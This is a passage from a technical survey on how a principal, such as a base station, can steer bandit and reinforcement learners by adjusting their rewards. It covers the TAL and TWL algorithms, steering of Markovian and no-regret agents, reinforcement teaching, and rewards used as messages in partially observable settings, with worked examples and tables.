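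where $\dagger$ marks the best arm. The first term comes from the warm start. Its $1/\Delta_{\min}^2$ reflects the pulls needed to distinguish the best arm from the runner-up, which the $M$ agents share. The second term is the cost of teaching each agent the result, which they cannot share. The bound on adjustment cost has the same two terms with $\mu_{k,m}$ in place of the leading $\Delta_k$, plus a term for raising every reward to 1 in the learning phase.

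For epsilon-greedy agents the regret is

$$O\!\left(\frac{K\Delta_{\max}\ln T}{\Delta_{\min}^2} + \sum_m \frac{K\Delta_{\max}\ln T}{\mu_{\dagger,m}^2}\right)$$

and the cost has the same form, with the average of each agent's favourite arm in place of $\Delta_{\max}$.

Regret and cost therefore both grow as $M \ln T$. No method can improve on this order for these agents, because neither quantity could grow more slowly even if the principal knew the target from the start. It is not known whether the dependence on the gaps and on $\mu_{\dagger,m}$ is also the best possible.

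Every agent must get some reward from the winning arm. If channel B is useless to one phone, lowering all the other channels to 0 makes them no worse than B, so the phone has no reason to prefer B. The station would then have to raise the phone's reward on B in every slot. The bounds also become very weak when $\mu_{\dagger,m}$ is small but above 0. For example, an agent that gets 0.1 from the winning arm contributes 25 times as much to the second term as one that gets 0.5.

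### Why Thompson sampling has no proof

Thompson sampling is another standard bandit rule. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average reward, draws one number from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved that its regret grows only logarithmically, so the rule works well for an agent learning without a teacher. However, TAL makes every arm give the same reward, which causes difficulty for the rule.

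Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, analysed two arms that always pay 1. After $n_1$ pulls of one arm and $n_2$ of the other, the agent pulls the first again with probability

$$\frac{n_1+1}{n_1+n_2+2}$$

After nine pulls of A and one of B, it picks A with probability 10/12. An early lead reinforces itself, and every split between the two arms is equally likely. If both arms always pay 0, the numerator becomes $n_2 + 1$, the probability of picking A falls to 2/12, and the counts even out. Under UCB1, the counts even out in both cases.

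TAL waits for the slowest agent before it closes an epoch, so one agent with unbalanced pulls delays all the others. With two arms that both give a reward of 1, a Thompson agent has a 10% chance of giving one of them less than 5% of its pulls. With ten such agents, there is about a 65% chance that at least one does this.

Shi and colleagues therefore suggest $\gamma_1 = 0$ for Thompson agents, and it works in their experiments. A proof would have to show that the agent explores evenly enough with any number of arms. It would also have to cover the warm start, which is harder to analyse for Thompson sampling than for UCB1.

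An agent that uses a modified rule may be easier to teach. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, widen the agent's distributions by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the run. They prove that the agent then divides its pulls evenly between two equally good arms, and that its regret increases by at most about that factor. Their proof covers at most two equally good arms, whereas TAL makes all the arms look equally good; they credit later work by Yan and Zhong with the general case. The principal cannot choose the agent's rule, so this helps only if the agent happens to use the modified version.

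### Teaching-While-Learning

TAL keeps sending agents to every arm until it can separate the best arm from the second best. In the five-agent example, arm 1 trails by 0.4, and the principal can rule it out long before it can separate arms 4 and 5. Teaching-While-Learning (TWL) drops such arms early. The principal keeps a list of active arms, and after each epoch it removes any arm whose interval lies wholly below another's. From then on, agents receive $\gamma_2$ for pulling a removed arm, while they receive $\gamma_1$ for pulling an active one. When only one active arm is left, agents receive its real rewards.

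Shi and colleagues ran this example for 50,000 steps. With their formula for $f(\psi)$, arms 1 and 2 would usually leave after the first epoch, arm 3 after the second and arm 4 after the third. While these arms are active, each agent would pull arms 1 and 2 about 150 times each, arm 3 about 770 times and arm 4 about 3,200 times. Under TAL it would pull each of them 3,200 times. An arm that leaves early also gives the agent fewer high rewards to unlearn.

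For UCB1 agents, the first term of the regret bound becomes

$$\frac{\ln T}{\mu_{\dagger,m}\,M\,\Delta_k}$$

so each arm contributes according to its own gap. In the example, the sum of $\Delta_k/\Delta_{\min}^2$ over the four losing arms is 100, while the sum of $1/\Delta_k$ is about 21. The bound on cost improves in the same way. (One of its terms has $\mu_{\dagger,m}^2$ in the theorem but $\mu_{\dagger,m}$ in the proof, which makes no difference to the growth with time.) For epsilon-greedy agents there is no separate gain in theory. Their proof needs $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 0$, and then active and removed arms pay the same, so TWL behaves exactly like TAL.

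### The experiments

Shi and colleagues tested both algorithms on the five-agent example and on 100 random cases of the same size, with each average drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agents either all used the same learning method (UCB1, epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling) or were a mixture of two UCB1 agents, two epsilon-greedy agents and one Thompson sampling agent.

With UCB1 agents, the two baselines failed as expected, Naively-Guess on regret and Naively-Align on cost. TAL and TWL kept both low, and TWL did better than TAL. With epsilon-greedy agents, TWL with $\gamma_1 = 1$ did better than the version that has a proof, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. A likely reason is that a single reward of 0 pulls a removed arm's average below 1, and an epsilon-greedy agent then immediately drops it for the active arms. With $\gamma_1 = 0$, removed and active arms look the same to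 the agents, so they keep exploring all of them. Thompson agents were highly unstable with $\gamma_1 = 1$ and stable with $\gamma_1 = 0$, which is consistent with Kalvit and Zeevi's analysis. The mixed group also converged on the best arm.

Shi and colleagues also tested both algorithms on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They divided the users at random into 15 groups, which served as agents, and the films into 15 groups, which served as arms. Five agents ran each of the three rules, and both algorithms again led the agents to the best arm. The ratings are real, but the agents are still simulated and always follow their bandit rules.

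The results appear as curves, without totals or a comparison to leaving the agents alone. But we can estimate the totals for UCB1 agents in the five-agent example using the balancing method from the warm start. The table assumes rewards of 0 or 1, $\gamma_1 = 1$ and $\gamma_2 = 0$.

| Method | Regret after 50,000 steps | Adjustment cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
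| Naively-Guess (average over the five guesses) | 50,000 | 3,000 | 53,000 |
| Naively-Align | 2,000 | 105,000 | 107,000 |
| TAL | 24,000 | 57,000 | 81,000 |
| TWL | 5,000 | 23,000 | 28,000 |

These rough figures show what the logarithmic bounds mean in practice. TAL's learning phase would take about 16,000 of the 50,000 steps, and the guarantee allows for 65,000, more than the whole run. If a unit of adjustment counts as much as a unit of regret, TAL would need roughly 160,000 steps to do better than no adjustment, while TWL would already do about as well as no adjustment. A base station whose phones stay connected for weeks would have enough steps for either algorithm.

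### Beyond UCB1 and epsilon-greedy

Shi and colleagues ask whether their approach would work for every no-regret agent, meaning any agent whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The answer is yes when the target is known. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can lead any such agent to a chosen arm in nearly all steps, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of steps. Finding the target is harder, because the learning phase of TAL relies on the agent to explore when all arms give the same reward. An agent that pulled only arm 1 in that phase would have zero regret and so still count as a no-regret agent, but the principal would learn nothing about the other arms. The principal could instead teach each arm in turn as a temporary target, but every change of target would require another warm start.

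Work since 2024 has mostly moved to payments that the principal offers openly. The closest successor, *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024), studies a single agent that is still learning the average reward it gets from each arm. The principal doesn't know which arm is best for itself and never sees the agent's rewards. Before each step, it announces a payment for each arm. If the agent always takes the arm with the highest estimated reward plus payment, the principal's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. If the agent also explores at random, the bound becomes $T^{2/3}$. For a related model, where the agent knows its true averages but sometimes explores, Liu and Ratliff reduce the best earlier bound from about $T^{11/12}$ to about $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, $\sqrt{T}$, $T^{2/3}$ and $T^{11/12}$ are about 320, 2,200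 and 38,000 at 100,000 steps. These worst-case bounds hold however close the arms are, whereas the logarithmic bounds for TAL grow without limit as the gap between arms closes, so the two kinds cannot be ranked directly. Liu and Ratliff's principal also eliminates arms, but it keeps returning to bad ones in some rounds because this helps it find the right payments later.

A changing population makes the problem harder. In *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025), agents of several types arrive in the worst possible order. If the principal does not know how each type responds and can offer an incentive for only one arm at a time, its regret against greedy agents grows linearly whatever strategy it uses. TAL avoids this difficulty because the same agents stay throughout.

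Other successors let the agents affect one another, as phones on a shared channel do. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), the principal first learns the agents' unknown rewards from their responses to payments, then steers any no-regret agents towards the outcome it wants. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) merges these two stages, much as TWL merges the stages of TAL. The principal keeps revising its recommendations while steering the agents, and its average payment per step shrinks towards zero.

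## Teaching an agent whose learning rule is unknown

In Yang and colleagues' model, the principal assumes nothing about how the agent learns, so it has to track the agent's whole history and practise on many agents. Shi and colleagues avoid both requirements, but their proofs cover only UCB1 and epsilon-greedy agents. A principal can also start from partial knowledge, such as a list of learning rules the agent might be using, or just the assumption that the agent keeps its regret low.

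### How the learning rule changes the response

Suppose phone 1 currently picks channel B 10% of the time and channel A otherwise. At each step, it multiplies the probability of each channel by $e^{\alpha \times \text{reward}}$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the simplest form of the natural policy gradient rule. Channel A gives the phone a reward of 0.9 and channel B gives it 0.7, and the station adds 0.4 to the reward for B.

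With a learning rate of 1, the phone picks B 90% of the time after 22 steps. With a learning rate of 0.7, it picks B only 71% of the time by then, and the station would have to add about 0.49 to reach 90% in the same number of steps. A station that doesn't know the learning rate therefore risks adding more than it needs to or missing the 90% target.

The phone's response helps the station work out the phone's learning rate. After one step, the probability that the phone chooses B is 11.9% with the higher learning rate and 11.3% with the lower one. But if the station added exactly 0.2, the two channels would give equal rewards, so the probability would stay at 10% whatever the learning rate, and the station would learn nothing about it. The principal therefore has to choose its adjustments partly for what they reveal about how the agent learns.

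### A list of candidate rules

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, study this problem for one or more agents that interact in a known game. They call agents Markovian if their next policy depends only on their current policy and the rewards they face:

$$\pi_{t+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid \pi_t,\; r + u_t)$$

Here $\pi_t$ contains all the agents' policies at step $t$, $r$ their own rewards, $u_t$ the principal's adjustments, and $f$ the learning rule. The adjustments lie between 0 and a maximum $U_{\max}$, so the principal can raise rewards but never lower them. Natural policy gradient fits this definition, but UCB1 does not, because its next choice depends on averages and pull counts that can't be determined from its current choice.

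The principal observes the agents' policies but does not know their learning rule, $f$. It has a finite list of candidate rules, $\mathcal{F}$, which must include the true one, and a simulator for each. It can practise on the simulators any number of times, but it interacts with the real agents only once, for $T$ steps. Unlike RL2RL, this method suits a principal with a single long-lived agent.

The principal looks for the steering strategy $\psi$ with the highest average score over the candidates. If $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the expected value when the agents learn by rule $f$ and the principal follows $\psi$, this average is

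$$J(\psi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|} \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \Bigl( \beta\, \mathbb{E}_f\bigl[\eta^{\text{goal}}(\pi_{T+1})\bigr] - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_f\bigl[\eta^{\text{cost}}(\pi_t, u_t)\bigr] \Bigr)$$

The term $\eta^{\text{goal}}$ scores the agents' final policy, for instance by its negated distance from a target policy or by the agents' total reward. The steering gap is the difference between this score and the best possible one. The term $\eta^{\text{cost}}$ is the expected total the agents collect from the adjustments at step $t$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of $\eta^{\text{goal}}$ relative to $\eta^{\text{cost}}$. The goal term depends only on the final policy, whereas the principal in the teaching MDP collects a system-level reward at every step.

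The principal's strategy depends on the past even though the agents' updates do not, because earlier responses are evidence about $f$. Huang and colleagues treat this as a POMDP in which the learning rule is hidden and the principal, not the agent, has the partial view. As in the corridor example, a belief can replace the history. The principal keeps a probability for each candidate learning rule and updates it after every response, so with two candidates it needs only one extra number.

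Huang and colleagues prove that a solution to this objective has a small steering gap under every candidate rule, provided that some strategy achieves an even smaller gap and $\beta$ is large enough. For natural policy gradient agents whose rule the principal knows, such strategies exist whenever the time and the maximum payment are sufficient and the agents start with some chance of taking every action. The condition on $\beta$ is demanding:

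$$\beta \ge \frac{U_{\max}\, N H T\, |\mathcal{F}|}{\varepsilon'}$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $H$ the number of moves in each play of the game, and $\varepsilon'$ the extra gap that the principal will accept. With two agents, one move, 500 steps, two candidates, a maximum payment of 10 and $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, $\beta$ would have to be at least 2 million. The experiment below has two agents and two candidates and uses values between 20 and 70, so the guarantee does not cover it.

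### Slow and fast learners

In the stag hunt, two agents each choose between hunting and gathering. Each gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, it gets nothing and the other gets 4. Both hunting and both gathering are Nash equilibria, meaning neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone. Hunting is better only if the other agent hunts more than two thirds of the time, so agents that start out cautious tend to end up gathering.

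Huang and colleagues had the agents learn by natural policy gradient. The learning rate varied randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the principal did not know whether its average was 0.7 or 1.0. They trained one strategy for each average and a third that uses the principal's belief about the average. Success means finishing within 0.01 of the best total reward. The results are averages over 25 starting policies.

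| Strategy | Success, slow learners (0.7) | Cost, slow learners | Success, fast learners (1.0) | Cost, fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Trained for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Uses the belief | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The strategy for fast learners gives too little reward to teach slow ones in time. The strategy for slow learners works on both but gives fast ones 2.6 more reward than necessary. The belief-based strategy avoids most of that excess, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it almost always reaches the goal at a reasonable cost.

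But the belief-based strategy fails with 13% of slow learners, while a cautious strategy that always treats the agents as slow would almost never fail. If both kinds of learner are equally common, the average cost is 9.4 for the cautious strategy and 8.3 for the belief-based one. Huang and colleagues give the steering gap priority over the cost, so the cautious strategy is better by their standard. The failures may come from the training, which they describe as not very stable, rather than from the use of a belief.

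The principal also has an easier task than a base station would, because at every step it sees the learning rate the agents have just used. About 20 observations are enough to tell an average of 0.7 from one of 1.0 with an error of around 1%, and the run lasts 500 steps. A base station sees only which channel the phone picks and would need many choices to estimate even the phone's current policy.

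Another experiment restricts what the principal sees but leaves its knowledge of the learning rule unchanged. Two agents controlled by neural networks move around a three-by-three grid that contains a stag and some hares. The principal sees only their recent movements, not their policies. The agents settled on the hares without steering, but learned to chase the stag together when the principal steered them.

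### Paying to find out how an agent learns

The belief over candidate rules becomes unwieldy when there are many of them, so Huang and colleagues split the run into two phases. The principal first chooses adjustments that help identify the rule, then steers the agents as if the most likely candidate were the true one.

They tested this on ten agents with no rewards of their own. The principal benefits only when all ten choose action A, which each agent initially does with probability 1/3. Some agents are "avaricious": their learning rate falls when their expected payment exceeds a threshold, so they take longer to reach the goal and may collect more on the way. Each agent is either ordinary, with no threshold, or avaricious, with a threshold of 0.25 or 0.75, so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ candidate combinations of types.

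When paid less than its threshold, an avaricious agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one, so the principal has to pay more than 0.75 to tell all three types apart. A principal that drew payments at random between 0 and 1 seldom paid that much and took more than 300 steps to identify the types. With the trained exploration strategy, the principal nearly always identified them correctly after 30 steps. In the remaining 470 steps, it did almost as well as a principal that knew the types from the start.

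Huang and colleagues report the final results for only three of the 59,049 combinations, none of which includes an agent with the lower threshold. The principal again sees samples of the learning rates. The avaricious agents follow a fixed rule that happens to bring them more money. An agent that understood the principal's method could instead change its behaviour during the first 30 steps and mislead the principal about its type.

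### Relying only on low regret

A principal may be unable to list the possible learning rules. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that the agents' rules are no-regret and that the principal knows a bound on their regret. Regret is how much more reward, including payments, an agent would have received by always making the single choice that was best in hindsight. The principal also knows the game and has a target equilibrium.

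In the simple case where each agent makes one choice per round and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the payment rule gives a small bonus $\alpha$ to an agent that plays its part in the target equilibrium. That agent receives a further 1 if any other agent fails to play its part. The table applies the rule to the stag hunt, with the rewards divided by 5 to fit the range.

| One agent's choice | If the other hunts | If the other gathers |
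|---|---|---|
| Hunt, without payments | 1 | 0 |
| Hunt, with payments | $1 + \alpha$ | $1 + \alpha$ |
| Gather | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Hunting is now better whatever the other agent does. Once both agents hunt, the principal no longer has to pay the larger amount, because neither needs compensation for the other's choice. In this game the agents would hunt even with $\alpha = 0$, but in some games the target action only ties with another, and a positive bonus is needed to break the tie.

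The principal does not need to know the learning rule because the target action is always at least $\alpha$ better than any other. Each time an agent takes a different action, its regret rises by at least $\alpha$. If its regret after $T$ rounds is at most $R$, it has taken other actions at most $R/\alpha$ times. A larger bonus lowers this limit, but the principal must give the bonus in every round in which the agent takes the target action. Balancing the two effects gives a bonus that shrinks as the planned run gets longer.

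For two agents with a regret bound of $\sqrt{T}$, the theorem guarantees the following:

| Rounds | Share of rounds at the target, at least | Average payment per agent and round, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 72% | 0.57 |
| 1 million | 91% | 0.18 |
| 100 million | 97% | 0.06 |

The average payment approaches zero, but the total keeps growing. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total is enough for every game and every low-regret learner. Agents that have settled on the worse of two equilibria incur no regret by staying there. In the game used for the proof, getting them to leave it for one round costs the principal more than half a unit. A budget of 100 therefore runs out in fewer than 200 such rounds, after which the agents can return to the old equilibrium permanently.

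The target also has to be an equilibrium, which excludes the case where phone 1's interest conflicts with the cell's. Channel A gives the phone 0.2 more than channel B, so the station would have to add at least 0.2 in nearly every slot to keep the phone on B. Vanishing payments can guide agents to a target but cannot keep them there if they would get more reward by leaving.

In games with several moves, a principal that observes each agent's full strategy, including what the agent would have done in situations that did not arise, needs about 16 times as many rounds to halve the bounds, the same as in the single-move case. If it sees only the moves actually played, it needs about 256 times as many rounds to halve the bound on payments. The largest payment it may need also grows with the length of the run, and no constant limit on it works for every game. In simulated games of this kind, Zhang,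 Farina and colleagues found that a maximum payment of 8 or less was usually enough to bring agents running CFR+, an algorithm developed for poker-like games, to the exact target.

Low regret is a weak assumption about the learning rule, but it excludes some learners. UCB1's guarantee assumes that each arm's average reward stays fixed, but in a game these averages shift as the other agents learn. Huang and colleagues also doubt that people with limited attention process their whole history carefully enough to keep regret low, so they study agents with short memories instead.

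Later work reduces what the principal must know about the game. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* gives a method that learns the agents' rewards even if their behaviour still reflects payments from long ago. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives an algorithm for very large populations when the principal knows neither the rewards nor how actions change the state. The algorithm keeps a set of environments that fit the data and narrows the set as the agents play.

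### Reading the learner from its behaviour

A principal can also learn which features of a learner matter. In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) train a teacher by reinforcement learning, much as Yang and colleagues do, but the teacher does not change the student's rewards. In a maze and a small grid of four rooms, it chooses where the student starts. For a simulated robot arm, it sets the goals that the student practises on, and for an image classifier, it sets the step size of each update. The teacher and student also have the same objective, since the teacher's reward depends on how quickly the student improves.

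How the teacher observes the student is the part most relevant to reward adjustment. The student's parameters determine what it will do next, but there may be thousands of them, and their raw values are hard to interpret. The teacher instead observes the student's responses to a sample of situations. A neural network encodes each situation with its response, combines the encodings into one short summary, and learns to make that summary useful for teaching. For a reinforcement learner, the responses can be its Q-values or its preferred actions. A base station could observe something like the preferred actions.

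This summary worked far better than the full parameters. The table gives the area under the student's learning curve, where higher is better.

| What the teacher sees | Four rooms | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Learned summary of behaviour | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| All the student's parameters | 2.1 | 13.9 |
| Hand-designed features | 24.6 | 31.2 |

The advantage over hand-designed features is much smaller, and for the robot arm it is within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues also chose the ten features for their bandit agents by hand, so a learned summary might add little there. It would be more useful when nobody knows which features to choose.

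Lewandowski and colleagues also tested whether a teacher can handle students unlike those it trained on. They trained the teacher to set step sizes for simple networks on artificial data, then used it to teach convolutional networks, which are designed for images. These students learned faster than with the best constant step size on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images, but the constant step size did better on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

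Setting a step size is a different task from adjusting rewards, so this is only indirect evidence about a base station. The stag hunt gives more direct evidence, although its agents differed only in how fast they learned. The strategy trained on slow learners transferred perfectly to fast ones, but at a higher cost. The strategy trained on fast learners failed with 87% of slow ones. A principal that has to train on a narrow range of learners is therefore safer with slow ones when missing the target is worse than overpaying.

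## What rewards can tell an agent that cannot see the state

Most of the agents discussed so far could see the full state. When part of the state is hidden from an agent, the principal may know the right action and still be unable to teach it, because the right action differs between situations that look the same to the agent.

### One average for all the hidden states

Consider an agent that chooses by its current observation $o$ alone and faces a new, unrelated situation each time. Let $h$ be the hidden state, $r(h,a)$ the environment's reward for action $a$, and $u(h,a)$ the principal's adjustment, which can depend on $h$ because the principal sees it. The agent cannot sort its experiences by $h$. It pools all the rewards it has received for action $a$ after observation $o$, and their average approaches

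$$Q(o,a) = \sum_h P(h \mid o)\,\bigl[r(h,a) + u(h,a)\bigr]$$

The agent settles on the action with the highest average. The principal can choose this action by changing the averages, but the action has to be the same for every hidden state that produces the observation $o$.

Suppose the hidden state is left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and the agent and the principal each earn 1 when the agent's action matches it. Going left averages 0.7 and going right averages 0.3, so the agent always goes left and is wrong three times in ten. The principal sees these mistakes and could penalize the agent whenever it goes left and the state is right. A penalty of 1 lowers the average for left to 0.4, which is still above 0.3, so the agent keeps going left. A penalty of 2 lowers it to 0.1. The agent then always goes right, even the seven times in ten when left is correct, and the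 system's reward falls to 0.3. No adjustment can raise that reward above 0.7, whereas a principal able to act would earn 1.

Seeing the hidden state does not give the principal finer control over this agent. A penalty of 2 for each wrong move to the left averages 0.6 per move to the left, so a flat penalty of 0.6 for every move to the left has the same effect and requires the same average adjustment. A better memory would not help the agent either, because each adjustment arrives after the action and the next hidden state is independent of the last one.

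In other environments the loss can be much larger. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look identical. A different action is right in each state. The right action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that saw the state would collect a discounted total of 10. An agent that always takes the same action gets −8 at best, because it is right once and then wrong at every later step. Choosing each action by a coin toss gives 0 on average. Alternating between the actions gives at least 8, but requires the agent to remember its last action. Raising $R$ can make all these gaps arbitrarily large.

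### Averages that shift with the agent's behaviour

In the left-right example, the weights $P(h \mid o)$ stay fixed because the agent's actions do not affect the hidden state. Usually the actions do affect it, so the averages change as the agent learns.

Suppose channel A needs one slot to clear after each use. It gives a phone a reward of 1 if it is clear and 0 if it is not, but the phone cannot observe whether it is clear. Channel B always gives 0.5. If the phone picks A at random in a share $q$ of its slots, A is clear in a share $1-q$ of those attempts, so A's average reward is $1-q$. A phone that uses A 10% of the time gets an average reward of 0.9 from it, which makes A look better than B. Once the phone uses A 90% of the time, that average drops to 0.1 and B looks better. If the phone keeps each usage rate long enough for its estimates to adjust, its preference switches back and forth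 indefinitely. Looking further ahead does not help a Q-learner here, because it cannot distinguish between slots and so adds the same estimate of future reward to both channels.

If a station's goal is for this phone to use A, measurements from the period when the phone mostly used B would be misleading. A is ahead by 0.4 in those measurements, so no adjustment seems necessary. After the phone switches to A, however, A is behind by 0.4, and the station has to make up the difference. The station therefore has to size its adjustments for the hidden states the phone will encounter after its behaviour changes.

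Singh and colleagues proved what Q-learning converges to if the agent explores by a fixed policy $\pi$ that keeps trying every action:

$$Q(o,a) = \sum_s P^{\pi}(s \mid o,a)\Bigl[R^a(s) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P^a(s,o') \max_{a'} Q(o',a')\Bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the full state, $R^a(s)$ the expected reward for action $a$ in it, and $P^a(s,o')$ the probability that $o'$ is the next observation. A principal's adjustments would add to $R^a(s)$. The superscript $\pi$ shows that the weights depend on the agent's exploration policy, so the values it learns do too. In an ordinary MDP, exploration affects how fast the agent's table converges but not the result. The theorem assumes a fixed exploration policy, so it does not cover most Q-learners, which shift towards their best-scoring actions as they learn. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) notes that Q-learning copes well with small departures from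 the Markov property, but that even simple environments can make it oscillate.

A longer memory reduces the problem. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) analyses agents that choose actions based on a window of recent history instead of a single observation. Their values also converge under a fixed exploration policy and depend on that policy, but the bound on the resulting loss shrinks exponentially as the window grows, provided the agent's initial uncertainty about the state fades as it observes more.

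The formula also points to a case where ordinary adjustments do help. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors that lead into identical-looking corridors, and only the first corridor ends in a prize of 2. A Q-learner keeps one value for "corridor", so it scores both doors the same. Singh and colleagues use a similar layout to show how learning one step at a time goes wrong when states look alike. A principal that sees the whole layout can break the tie by adding a reward of 0.1 for choosing the first door. This works because the agent can see the doors when it chooses between them, and only lacked a reward early enough to connect the prize with the choice.

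### When the reward becomes a message

Now suppose the hidden state stays the same for two rounds before the environment draws a new one. An agent that chooses only by its current observation goes left twice and earns 1.4 on average. An agent that also remembers its last action and reward can work out the state after going left in the first round, because a reward of 1 means the state is left and a reward of 0 means it is right. It earns 0.7 on average in the first round and 1 in the second, or 1.7 in total.

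Here the environment's reward gives the agent the information it needs, so the principal need not act. The principal matters when the agent's own reward is uninformative. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 whatever it does, and only the system-level reward depends on whether the action matches the state. The agent then lacks both the principal's goal and the principal's knowledge of the state. Without help, it is indifferent between the two actions, and if it chooses by coin toss, the system earns an average of 1.0 over the two rounds.

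The principal takes 0.1 off the agent's reward for every mismatch. This lowers the agent's reward by 0.03 on average when it goes left and by 0.07 when it goes right, so even an agent without memory learns to go left, and the system earns 1.4. An agent with memory also learns to switch after a reward of 0.4, which brings the system to 1.7. The gain from 1.0 to 1.4 comes from the incentive the adjustment creates, and the further gain to 1.7 comes from the information it gives the agent.

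Because the message arrives after the action, it is useful only if the hidden state lasts. Suppose that after each round the state stays the same with probability $p$ and is otherwise redrawn. An agent that always matches the previous state is right with probability $p + 0.58(1-p)$, which is about 0.96 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.79 for $p = 0.5$. When $p$ is below about 0.29, always going left is better, so the message doesn't help.

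A single reward can also distinguish more than two cases. In the corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent needed two unsuccessful moves east to become 74% sure that it was in square 4. A principal with three possible adjustments could assign a different one to each empty square and so tell the agent its position after its first move.

The agent can use such a message only if its last reward is available when it chooses an action. A Q-learner meets this condition if its table has a row for each combination of observation, last action and last reward, but not if it has only one row per observation. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier inputs from step to step, can use the message if those inputs include past actions and rewards. If it receives only observations, rewards still change its weights during training, but it cannot base its choice on the last reward.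 Agents that can use the message can learn by trial and error, without modeling the principal, that switching after a 0.4 leads to higher rewards, as long as the principal keeps the same code for many rounds.

The principal can also steer a fast learner through the learner's own estimates. In the version where the agent itself receives 1 for a match, suppose it has scores of 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right and moves halfway towards each new reward. It goes left, which is wrong, and the environment gives 0. If the principal subtracts another 0.2, the score for left falls to 0.25, so the agent goes right in the second round and matches. The principal then cuts that reward from 1 to 0.1, which lowers the score for right to 0.2, so the agent starts the next pair of rounds with left again. The principal has used the scores as a memory, which the agent otherwise lacks. The adjustments total 1.1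 for a gain of 1, so they are not worth making with $\alpha = 1$. With a small step size, a single reward barely changes a score, and the averaging limit holds.

### Adding rewards to the agent's beliefs

An agent that keeps a belief state does not automatically learn from its rewards. The standard update uses only the action and the next observation. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argued that this wastes information and proposed an update that includes the reward. Izadi (2007), in *On Knowledge Representation and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, gives it as

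$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\, T(s,a,s')\, O(a,s',z)\, P(r \mid s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''} \sum_s b(s)\, T(s,a,s'')\, O(a,s'',z)\, P(r \mid s,a,s'')}$$

where $b$ is the old belief, $T$ the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, $O$ the probability of observation $z$, and the last factor the probability of reward $r$. In the two-round example with a reward of 1 for a match, the standard belief after going left stays at 0.7 and 0.3 whatever the reward. With the extra factor, a reward of 0 rules out the left state, and the belief in right jumps to 1.

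Izadi tested the update on five standard problems. The first test ran the same random policy for 100 steps with each kind of belief and measured the remaining uncertainty. Using rewards clearly reduced the uncertainty in three problems. In the other two, a small grid and a shuttle-docking task, rewards added little to the observations and made no noticeable difference. The next table shows the discounted reward the agent collected with an approximate planner.

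| Problem | Standard beliefs | Beliefs that use rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 240.63 | 352.9 |
| Coffee | −1.92 | −0.97 |
| Shuttle | 32.95 | 32.96 |
| 4×4 grid | 3.73 | 3.75 |
| Line with two goals | 1.24 | 0.48 |

Performance improved in two of the three problems where rewards were informative. The drop in the last row is strange, since extra information cannot hurt an agent that plans well. An exact planner found the same optimum, 0.466, with both kinds of belief, so the 1.24 may reflect a different starting point or an error. Using rewards made the approximate planner take 31 times as long on the network problem, but it let an exact planner quickly solve the coffee problem, which it could not otherwise solve within five hours.

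These agents know the exact rule that produces their rewards, and nobody chose the rewards to inform them. A principal could make the rewards more informative, but an agent that mistakes implicit adjustments for the environment's own rewards can also draw false conclusions. Suppose the state is left and the agent goes left, which would earn a reward of 1. If the principal cuts that reward to 0 for a reason other than informing the agent, the agent becomes certain that the state is right.

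### One signal with two jobs

Using rewards to send a message can also distort the agent's incentive. Suppose that in the first of two rounds the principal gives the agent 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, and in the second round 1 for a match. This reveals the state just as well as rewarding a match in the first round would. But in the first round the agent expects 0.3 if it goes left and 0.7 if it goes right, and in the second it expects 1 either way. It therefore learns to start with the action that is usually wrong, and the system earns 1.3 instead of 1.7.

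In theory, the principal can avoid this by setting an action's average reward, which determines its appeal, separately from the variation around that average, which carries the message. To do so, it must know how often each hidden state occurs and have enough room to vary the rewards within the permitted range. Small variations require little adjustment and barely affect the incentive, but random noise in the agent's own rewards can obscure them. The principal sees each reward before passing it on and could remove the noise, but this would require more adjustment. Sending the information through a separate channel would avoid the difficulty.

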